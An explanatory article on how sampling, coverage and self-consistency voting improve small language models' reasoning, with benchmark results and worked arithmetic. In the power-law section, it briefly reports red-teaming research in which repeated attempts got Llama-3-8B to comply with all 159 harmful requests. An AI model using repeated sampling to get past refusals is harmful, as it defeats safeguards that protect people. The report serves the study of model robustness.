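# Inference-time techniques that help small language models reason: self-consistency, verifiers and least-to-most prompting

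## Small models, sampled answers and the tests used to measure them

Inference-time techniques make a trained language model's answers more accurate by using more computation on each answer, without changing the model's learned parameters. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, calls these techniques inference-time scaling, while other writers call them test-time compute. Three approaches recur in research on small models. Self-consistency has the model answer the same question many times and returns the most common final answer. Verification uses a second model or a program to score the candidate solutions, or the steps inside them, and keeps the best. Decomposition, which includes least-to-most prompting, splits a hard problem into easier ones for the model to solve.

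Researchers mostly test these methods on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. One problem from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, describes a kennel with 3 German Shepherds and 2 Bulldogs (slightly reworded here). Each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each Bulldog eats 3, and the problem asks how many kilograms the dogs need for a week. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, so the dogs need 147 kilograms for seven days.

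Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, gave this problem to a model with 6 billion parameters. Always taking its most probable next word, the model multiplied 5 by 7 for the Shepherds and 2 by 7 for the Bulldogs, added 35 and 14, and answered 49. A calculator did the arithmetic correctly, but the solution ignores how many Shepherds there are and how much a Bulldog eats. Another copy of the model then wrote 100 solutions, choosing words with some randomness, and a verifier picked one that reaches 147. The comparison is imperfect because the first copy had trained for 20 passes over the practice problems and the second for only 2, and the researchers admit to some cherry-picking among their printed examples. But a model of this size could clearly write the correct solution, even though its most probable attempt was wrong.

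### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The list of possible tokens is fixed and has about 262,000 entries in the Gemma 4 models, according to Google DeepMind's model card. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. A simple rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop".

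Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives one fixed answer per question. Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A complete solution drawn this way is called a sample, and N is the number of samples drawn for one question.

Temperature, written T, controls how random the model's choice of token is. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, they become 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15 at T = 0.7, which favours the most likely token more strongly. At T = 2 they become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, which is closer to even. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so "T = 0" is another name for greedy decoding. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) used T = 0 when the model had one guess and T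 = 0.7 when it had 100, because they found that those values worked best. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same two values. The recommended temperature for Gemma 4 is 1.0.

Sampling can differ greatly from greedy decoding over a whole solution, even though the most probable token is still the likeliest pick at each step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step. A random draw then follows the greedy path for ten steps with probability 0.45¹⁰, or about one time in 2,900.

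Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable text, either. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4. The most probable next token has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a pair of tokens with probability 0.18, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36. In the kennel problem, an early choice of this kind, writing "5 x 7" before counting the dogs, determined the outcome.

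A model's score on a whole test can be higher or lower with greedy decoding than its average score with sampling. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), LIMO-v2 scored 63.3% with greedy decoding on a 30-problem competition test, while its sampled runs averaged 54.1% and ranged from 33.3% to 70.0%. Qwen3-Thinking scored 73.3% with greedy decoding, below its sampled average of 80.4%.

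A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because the model can use everything it has already written, so a result such as "21 kilograms per day" is available for the next step. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Asking a current model for a chain of thought changes its accuracy much less. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B scores 75.1% on GSM8K with such a prompt and 74.8% without it, while Qwen2.5-3B scores 81.7% with it and 79.1% without. This is probably because these models have had a lot of training on worked solutions and write out their steps even without being asked.

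### What counts as small, and why people use small models

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues did much of their work on a 6-billion-parameter model, which was small compared with OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model and more convenient for research. The largest open models now have between several hundred billion and a trillion parameters, and there is no agreed cutoff for a small model. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) notes definitions with upper limits of 3, 7 or even 24 billion parameters, while *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) puts small models between hundreds of millions and a few billion. Here, a small model has roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer, which includes the 2021 model and everything that runs on a phone.

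The most obvious reason to use a small model is that it needs less memory. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes 2 bytes, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 gigabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes with every parameter rounded to 4 bits. A model with 744 billion parameters needs about 370 gigabytes even at 4 bits. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones can now run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, and Apple designed a 3-billion-parameter model for the iPhone 15 Pro.

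The rounding reduces accuracy, though, and the smallest models lose a lot. Yang and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of two models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. On GSM8K with greedy decoding, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 20.5% and the larger model's from 37.5% to 15.0%.

Privacy is another reason to use small models. A model that runs on a phone can work with someone's messages without sending them to a server. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this also saves the service provider the cost of running that server. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page advertises that its two smallest models can run completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

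Small models are cheaper on a server too. The price list beside Vals AI's *MATH 500* results shows Llama 3.1 at $0.18 per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version and $3.50 for the 405-billion-parameter version. One answer from the large model therefore costs as much as about 19 equally long answers from the small one.

### What extra answers cost

Yang and colleagues measure computation in generation passes, so a greedy answer counts as 1 and N samples count as N. This works well for comparing methods on one model because it does not depend on the hardware. It is less suitable for comparing different models, because their answers differ greatly in length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, recorded an average of 316 tokens per GSM8K answer for Qwen2.5-3B and 1,973 for Qwen3-1.7B. The second is a long-reasoning model, trained to write long chains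 of thought, often by reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) or by imitating a model that already writes them. On average, one of its answers uses about as many tokens as six from Qwen2.5-3B. The total number of tokens written is therefore the safer unit.

Generating more tokens also takes more time. According to Google's *Gemma 4* documentation, the smallest Gemma 4 model generates 56 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro and reads 2,878, so the length of the question hardly matters. At that generation speed, a 316-token answer takes about 6 seconds, 16 generated one after another take a minute and a half, and 100 take more than nine minutes. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 13,225 tokens on competition problems, so one such answer would take about four minutes and 16 would take an hour. A device with enough memory can generate several samples at once, which shortens the wait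 but does not reduce the number of tokens. Laptops are much faster. Yang and colleagues generated all 9,600 of their answers, from models of 1 billion parameters or fewer, in about 6.7 hours on one MacBook.

### GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME24

GSM8K has about 8,500 math word problems, and Cobbe and colleagues set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes 2 to 8 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. They estimated from their checks that just under 2% of the problems contain an error or an ambiguity, so scores in the high nineties are close to the highest a model can be expected to reach.

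MATH-500 is harder. Its problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. *When2Think* (2026) explains that researchers drew the 500 at random and kept them apart because other problems from MATH's test portion had gone into PRM800K, a training set for verifiers. Vals AI draws its own 500 problems from MATH, and a sample question on its page asks for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model's solution is sensible almost to the end. It reduces the sum to 3 plus three squares and estimates the squares at 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but then adds them up to about 8 instead of 9, so it answers 11 instead of 12.

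AIME24 consists of the two 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a selective competition for school students. It has 30 problems, each with a whole number from 000 to 999 as its answer, so blind guessing is nearly useless. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, which makes scores noisy. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives Qwen3-4B 60.0% with a standard error of 9.1 points, so a similar model that scored 50% might be just as good. At the same 60%, the standard error would be about 1.5 points on a test of 1,000 problems and 2.2 points on MATH-500. A gain of two or three points from a new technique can be meaningful on GSM8K, but on a single run of AIME24 it is at most one problem.

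The tests differ in difficulty. Before any further training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model in *Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (2026) scored 82.3% on GSM8K, 60.4% on MATH-500 and 10.0% on AIME24 with one answer per problem. With 16 samples per problem, at least one answer was correct for 40.0% of the AIME24 problems, but the correct answer would still have to be picked from the samples.

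### How models score in 2026

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model, to solve 80% of GSM8K after ordinary training on its problems. Several models with under 4 billion parameters now score above 80% with one answer per problem. The table shows three small models, with GSM8K and MATH-500 figures and average answer lengths from Liu and colleagues. The AIME24 scores come from *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* for Llama and from *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) for the other two.

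| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | Tokens per answer | MATH-500 | Tokens per answer | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 77.7% | 205 | 29.0% | 657 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 79.0% | 978 | 80.6% | 4,887 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 90.7% | 1,973 | 88.2% | 5,001 | 48.3% |

The first two models are nearly level on GSM8K and more than 50 points apart on MATH-500. The second is a long-reasoning model with half the parameters, and it spends about seven times as many tokens on each MATH-500 answer. Much of what separates small models today is this kind of training rather than size. (Measurement matters as well. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* has Qwen3-1.7B at 93.4% on MATH-500, five points above the figure from Liu and colleagues, who cut answers off at 16,000 tokens.)

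Frontier models score close to the maximum on all three tests. GPT-5 leads Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500* page with 99.4%, and Vals AI has stopped running its version of that test on new models because the scores no longer separate them. *AgentMath* (2025) reports 93.4% on AIME24 for OpenAI's o4-mini, and Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025* page lists GPT-5.2 at 99.0%.

Models may also have seen the answers to old public tests in training. Researchers have argued over whether this happened with MATH-500 and the Qwen2.5 models, the starting point for many small reasoning models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* responds to this concern by comparing dates. Its 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker started from a Qwen2.5 model released in September 2024, and further training raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 4.3% to 74.4%. The starting model could not have trained on the 2025 AIME, which did not exist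 when the model was released. The dates do not rule out overlap in the later training data, which the developers filtered for overlaps with the tests.

The 2026 AIME is newer still, and small models' scores on it vary widely. The two smallest Gemma 4 models score 37.5% and 42.5%. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and 94.3% for the paper's own 3-billion-parameter model. The same paper reports 95.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 95.8% for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that depend more on stored knowledge, the 3-billion-parameter model scores 70.2% and GLM-5 scores 86.0%.

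## Whether a correct answer is among the samples

Drawing more samples helps only if the model writes at least one correct solution and a selection rule then picks it. Coverage, which many papers call pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is correct. Suppose a model covers 80 of 100 problems and the rule picks a correct sample for 60 of those 80. Accuracy is then 60%, the 80% coverage times the rule's 75% success rate on the covered problems. Every sample for the other 20 problems is wrong, so the accuracy of methods that choose among the samples, such as voting and best-of-N, cannot exceed coverage. A method that writes a new answer, for example by revising a sample, can exceed this limit.

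With the same coverage, accuracy can vary a lot depending on how the final answer is selected. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared two selection methods on the same eight samples per problem from Qwen2.5 models. In one, the model named the best of its own samples, and in the other, a program chose the most common answer. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% with the first method and 69.3% with the second. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.7% and 92.7%, a gap small enough to be chance.

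### The formula for one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries. One sample is wrong with probability 1 − p. The program draws each sample separately, so the probabilities multiply, and all N samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1 and N = 10, the chance that all ten samples fail is 0.9^10, or 0.35, so coverage is 65%. With p = 0.01 and N = 100, it is 63%. For any small p, taking N = 1/p samples gives coverage of about 63%. Reaching 95% takes roughly three times as many samples, or 29 at p = 0.1 and 299 at p = 0.01. If p = 0, coverage is zero at any N.

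Real models come close to that last case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of older models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a set of competitive programming problems. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of eight models, and none of the models solved any of them. The researchers suspect Pythia saw too little code in training. Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters, went from solving 0.02% of the same problems with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

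Researchers estimate p, the chance that a single sample is correct, by drawing a large batch of samples and counting the correct ones. If 2 of 100 samples are correct, the estimate is p = 0.02, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives an 18.3% chance that ten samples include a correct one. Brown and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of ten from those 100 samples that contain a correct one, which is 19.1%. Their method is right on average, whereas the simpler one gives slightly low estimates. Neither method can reliably detect a very small p. A problem with p = 0.005 produces no correct answer in 100 samples about 61% of the time, and both methods then estimate the chance of solving it as zero.

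### Why a whole test improves more slowly

Putting a model's average score into the formula makes coverage look much higher than it is. Suppose half the problems in a test have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.01, so a single sample scores 25.5% on average. If every problem had p = 0.255, ten samples would cover 95% of them. With the actual mix, ten samples cover nearly all of the easy half and about 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. A hundred samples cover 82%. Coverage grows slowly after the first few samples because most of the problems still uncovered are ones the model almost never solves.

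Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) expressed this as an inequality in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. Let m be the average probability of a wrong answer and v the variance of p across problems, which measures how widely p is spread. With N ≥ 2 samples, average coverage cannot exceed 1 − (m² + v)^(N/2). At the same average score, a wider spread lowers this limit. The limit is loose, though. For the test above with ten samples, it is 91%, while the actual coverage is 55%.

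Brown and colleagues measured coverage as the number of samples, N, grew over four orders of magnitude. For most models and tasks, coverage c closely followed an exponentiated power law, c ≈ exp(aN^b), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Under this curve, once a model covers most of a test, multiplying N by a given factor always divides the uncovered share by about the same amount. Llama-3-8B covered 82.9% of 128 MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.44%, all but two, with 10,000. Between those points, each fourfold increase in samples roughly halved the uncovered share. By contrast, if 100 samples missed a single problem 17.1% of the time, 10,000 samples would practically never miss it.

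Not every curve followed the law closely, and Llama-3-8B's curve on formal proofs was an exception. Models from the same family tended to have curves of the same shape, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's samples to reach the same coverage.

The power law is puzzling, because each problem's failure rate should fall exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the Pythia data on MATH and found that individual problems do follow this exponential. The slow growth appears only in the average, and it comes from a small fraction of problems with a tiny p. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a test, each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, but the average share of problems without a correct sample after N samples is 1/(N + 1). This is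 a power law, which gives 9.1% after ten samples and 1.0% after a hundred.

They proved more generally that, for large N, the uncovered share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b), with b positive, when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. When b = 1, the density near zero is flat, as in the even spread. When b is below 1, problems are concentrated near zero and coverage grows more slowly. The Llama-3-8B figures above correspond to a b of about one half.

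The explanation also accounts for an exception. When other researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama-3-8B to comply with 159 harmful requests, the rate at which it resisted fell faster than any power law. Every request worked within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the average decline. For choosing N, the number of problems with a very small p therefore matters more than the average score.

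### Training too long narrows the samples

Training can raise a model's one-guess score while lowering its coverage. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model further on the GSM8K practice problems for 100 epochs (passes over the data). The share of test problems it solved with one guess rose almost throughout. The share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attribute the fall to overconfidence from seeing the same problems repeatedly, which makes the model's samples explore fewer solutions. They therefore trained the model that writes samples for the verifier for only two epochs.

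More training can raise single-sample accuracy while lowering coverage. If two problems each have p = 0.3, one sample scores 30% on average and, by the formula, ten samples cover 97%. If more training moves the first problem to p = 0.8 and the second to p = 0, one sample scores 40% on average, but ten samples cover only 50%, and drawing more cannot raise coverage above that.

Dang and colleagues saw this in smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. With longer fine-tuning, the values of p for Gemma on GSM8K moved towards 0 and 1. Its 100 samples per problem contained fewer distinct answers and sequences of arithmetic operations, and the model ended up repeating nearly the same solution. Raising the temperature restored some variety but made the average sample worse. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model worked better, raising both the one-guess score and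 the coverage, but it changes the weights, so it has to be done by whoever trains the model.

They also estimated how much coverage is lost because samples repeat each other. The best Gemma version on GSM8K covered 67% of problems with four samples. With its four most probable different answers instead, it would have covered 83%. Samples that differ in wording do not necessarily differ in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a measure of variety in wording stayed level or rose during training while variety in meaning fell. It fell most on easy tasks with one dominant way to solve them.

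Reinforcement learning raises the same worry, but the evidence looks contradictory. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after such training. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. In one run, the one-guess score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage with 256 samples fell. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports no consistent loss of coverage. With 5 and 10 samples, coverage mostly rose along with the one-guess score.

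The two results are compatible, because 5 or 10 samples are too few to reach the point where the curves cross. For a small model on a phone, limited to ten samples at most, the reinforcement-trained version is usually the better choice. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did not have this tradeoff in the case that Yue and colleagues tested. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correct answer among its samples more often than its starting model did, at every sample count they measured.

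### The gap between coverage and accuracy

High coverage often adds little to the final score. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24 with budgets of 4 to 256 samples and chose answers with several process verifiers, which score each step of a solution. As the budget grew, coverage rose a great deal, but accuracy rose only moderately, even with the better verifiers.

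When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the selection method that gained most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. That method therefore solved about 49% of the covered problems at 100 samples and 42% at 10,000. The problems covered only by the extra samples tend to have a very small p. At p = 0.001, 10,000 samples contain about ten correct solutions and 9,990 wrong ones. The problem counts as covered, but a vote will almost certainly miss the correct answer, and a verifier has to rank one of the ten correct solutions above every wrong one.

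The gap can be much narrower when samples are not independent. Some decoding methods copy promising partial solutions while the model is writing and drop others, so that the finished samples share their beginnings. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) gives coverage for three small models under a method of this kind:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.9% | 84.8% | 20.0% |
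| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.8% | 87.0% | 22.2% |

In these and two further tests, coverage was always higher than the accuracy of majority voting, by a median of 4.2 points. A narrow gap can be a result of low coverage, because samples that share a beginning tend to be right or wrong together. On GSM8K there is little left to gain. On the AIME problems, even a perfect selection rule would leave these models at 22% or lower.

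### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Coverage on mathematics tests is based only on final answers, so a sample with faulty reasoning and a lucky answer counts as correct. Luck matters more as N grows. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. By the coverage formula, 16 blind guesses would cover 1.6% of the problems, 256 would cover 23% and 1,000 would cover 63%. Models guess some answers more often than others and do better than blind guessing, so they would cover even more problems by luck. Pythia-160M's coverage of MATH rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and much of that gain is probably luck.

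On easier problems, correct answers reached through flawed reasoning seem to be rare. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B that had reached the expected answer on GSM8K, and judged the reasoning sound in 96 and flawed in six. The other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong, and were marked correct because they made the same mistake. The larger Llama-3-70B never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 tries, and this was the only problem it appeared to fail.

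Yue and colleagues examined the hardest problems, those a model solves in fewer than 5% of its samples. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME24, excluding one ambiguous case. One valid solution is enough to show that the model can reach the answer without guessing, so by this count little of the coverage was luck, although six AIME24 problems are a very small sample.

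Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions line by line. In one solution with the right final answer, the model assumed the values of a function at three points without justifying them. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning grew with the difficulty of the test, and more sampling did not reduce it. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower share of such answers than the much larger general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which tended to skip steps. Hand checking also lowered coverage more than it lowered the accuracy of best-of-N, so much of the apparent room for better selection on hard problems did not exist.

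Lucky answers also affect the argument about reinforcement learning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as covered only if some sample had both the right answer and sound reasoning. When only the answer had to be right, a 32-billion-parameter model caught up with its reinforcement-trained version as samples increased. Under the stricter count, the trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of samples up to 1,024, though the difference was much less clear on MATH-500. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand. The judge makes mistakes, but the gap on AIME remained even when a solution counted only if every verdict on it was favourable.

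## Self-consistency: choosing the most common answer

The simplest way to pick one answer from many samples is to choose the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It needs a program that checks whether two final answers match, but no second model or further training.

### The procedure

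The method has three steps. The prompt gives the model a few worked examples (eight handwritten ones in the original arithmetic tests) followed by the question, so that the model writes a chain of thought and ends with a phrase such as "The answer is 18". The program then draws N samples at a temperature above zero. Finally, it reads the answer at the end of each sample and returns the most common one. If sample i ends in the answer aᵢ, the method returns

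argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gives the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The argmax picks the answer with the most votes. That answer can have far less than half the votes, although people often call this a majority vote.

One of the original examples describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The two solutions share little text, but both count as votes for 25.

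This is why the method ignores the reasoning when it counts. Correct solutions can take many forms, so two samples almost never match word for word, and a vote on whole solutions would give each of them one vote. The useful quantity is the total probability of reaching an answer by any route:

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r, a)

The sum runs over every chain of thought r that could lead to a, and the share of samples ending in a estimates it. Statisticians call this marginalizing out the reasoning. Suppose a model writes one particular wrong solution with probability 0.20 and four different correct solutions with probability 0.10 each, and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over other wrong answers. The most probable solution is wrong, but the correct answer has a total probability of 0.40, so it is the most likely to win a vote.

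Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the whole solution. On GSM8K with PaLM-540B, plain counting scored 74.4%. Weights adjusted for the length of the solution scored 74.1%, because the model rated nearly all its solutions as about equally likely. Unadjusted weights scored only 59.9%. The unadjusted probability of a text shrinks with every token, so this kind of weighting probably favours short solutions, right or wrong. (Weights from a trained verifier carry more information than the model's own probabilities.)

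### What the vote converges on

With many samples, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that a single sample ends in that answer, so the most probable answer almost always wins. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* by comparing the most probable answer with each other answer in turn. On average, each new sample adds to the most probable answer's lead, so the chance that the other answer is ahead shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows.

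Whether voting helps on a problem depends on how often the model is right and how it spreads its wrong answers. If the right answer has probability 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each, then in 40 samples the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4. The vote is correct roughly nine times in ten.

Suppose each sample still has a 30% chance of giving the right answer, but a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the rest scattered among other answers. With 40 samples, the right answer gets about 12 votes and the wrong one about 16. The vote is correct only about one time in five, which is worse than a single sample. With 400 samples, it is correct less than one time in a hundred.

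Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most probable answer. They show that the vote settles on the mode exponentially fast, whether or not the mode is correct. A wrong mode is common on harder tests. On MATH-500, wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of the problems, both for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Drawing more samples cannot fix these errors, even though the samples may include a correct answer for many of the problems.

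### When more votes lower the score

The effect on a whole test is easiest to see when each problem has only two possible answers. With five votes, the majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is the chance that one sample is right. At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so accuracy rises from 60% with one vote to 68% with five. At p = 0.4 the same formula gives 32%, down from 40%.

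If half the problems in a test have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4, the gains and losses from voting cancel, and average accuracy stays at 50% for any odd number of votes. With 101 votes, the model gets about 98% of the first half right and 2% of the second, a gain of about 38 points on one half and an equal loss on the other. An experimenter who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that voting has no effect.

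The cancellation is exact only because 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from one half. With other values, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Chen, Davis and colleagues tested a synthetic set with p = 0.85 on the easy problems and p = 0.4 on the hard ones, and found this pattern. If the two kinds are equally common, the arithmetic gives:

| Votes | Accuracy at p = 0.85 | Accuracy at p = 0.4 | Average |
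|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.0% | 51.0% |

Two extra votes can change the result only when the count is close. On the easy problems, the count is rarely close after the first few votes, so more votes barely improve accuracy. Close counts remain common for much longer on the hard problems, where each extra pair of votes makes a few more results wrong that had been correct by luck.

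For tests made of two kinds of problem, there is a formula for the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easy problems, p₁ the chance of a right answer on an easy problem (above one half) and p₂ the chance on a hard one (below one half). When accuracy rises and then falls, the peak is near

N = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the values in the table this gives 3.96, and accuracy in the table peaks at 3 votes, with 5 almost level. Accuracy can also fall at first and rise later, as Chen, Davis and colleagues saw with p = 0.65 on the easy problems and 0.1 on the hard ones. The model quickly loses the few hard problems it was getting right by luck, while the gains on the easy ones take many votes.

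Real questions behave the same way. The researchers had GPT-3.5 check 500 factual claims from a collection called AVERITEC, choosing among four verdicts. As they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose at first and later fell. On one claim the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so voting made it reliable. On another it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time, so enough votes always produced the wrong verdict. The researchers' formulas require knowing how many problems of each kind a test contains, which takes a set of problems with known answers.

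### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested four families of models, none of them small by today's standards. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over 10 runs. The baseline was greedy decoding with the same worked examples. The last column of the table is the gain divided by the share of problems that greedy decoding got wrong.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, 40 votes | Share of errors removed |
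|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 13% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 175 billion | 14.6% | 23.4% | 10% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 41% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 60.1% | 78.0% | 45% |

These gains were very large for a method that involved no training. PaLM and the newer GPT-3 beat the best earlier GSM8K score of 55%, which had needed training on the problems and a 175-billion-parameter verifier. UL2 gained little, and smaller versions of LaMDA gained less than larger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had not yet learned to do arithmetic. A more general reason is that voting converges on a model's most probable answer, which for the weak models was wrong on most problems. Voting can even make a model fail problems that it solves with greedy decoding, as Yang and colleagues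 found with models of 1 billion parameters or fewer.

The 2022 experiments also compared voting with other ways of using the same number of samples, such as keeping only the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability. On code-davinci-001, keeping the most probable sample improved on greedy decoding, but by much less than voting did, because the model's probabilities barely separated right solutions from wrong ones. Weighting the votes had not helped for the same reason.

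Wang and colleagues also compared voting over sampled solutions with beam search, which builds several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. They tested both methods with UL2 on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and MultiArith (short arithmetic problems). On AQuA, beam search fell from 23.6% with one candidate to 19.3% with five and 16.1% with ten, while voting scored 24.9% with five samples and 25.3% with ten. On MultiArith, voting was slightly behind at five (11.3% against 12.0%) but ahead at ten (12.3% against 11.3%). They report that voting significantly outperformed beam search on both tests. On AQuA, voting among beam-search solutions did worse than voting among samples, probably because high-probability solutions tend to resemble one another.

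Voting seems to work because the sampled reasoning varies. With LaMDA on GSM8K, voting over 40 samples from one prompt scored 27.7%, while voting over the greedy answers from 40 orderings of the worked examples scored 19.2%. Voting also helped less when the prompt asked for equations alone instead of sentences, raising accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.5%, because a short equation allows fewer different ways of reasoning.

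The researchers tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples and recommend starting with 5 or 10, because accuracy usually levels off soon after that. By the arithmetic above, a two-answer problem with p = 0.85 reaches 97% accuracy after five votes, while one with p = 0.6 needs about 41 votes to reach 90%. Accuracy on a test therefore levels off early when few of its problems have a close contest between the top two answers. In a close contest, halving the gap between the two answers roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

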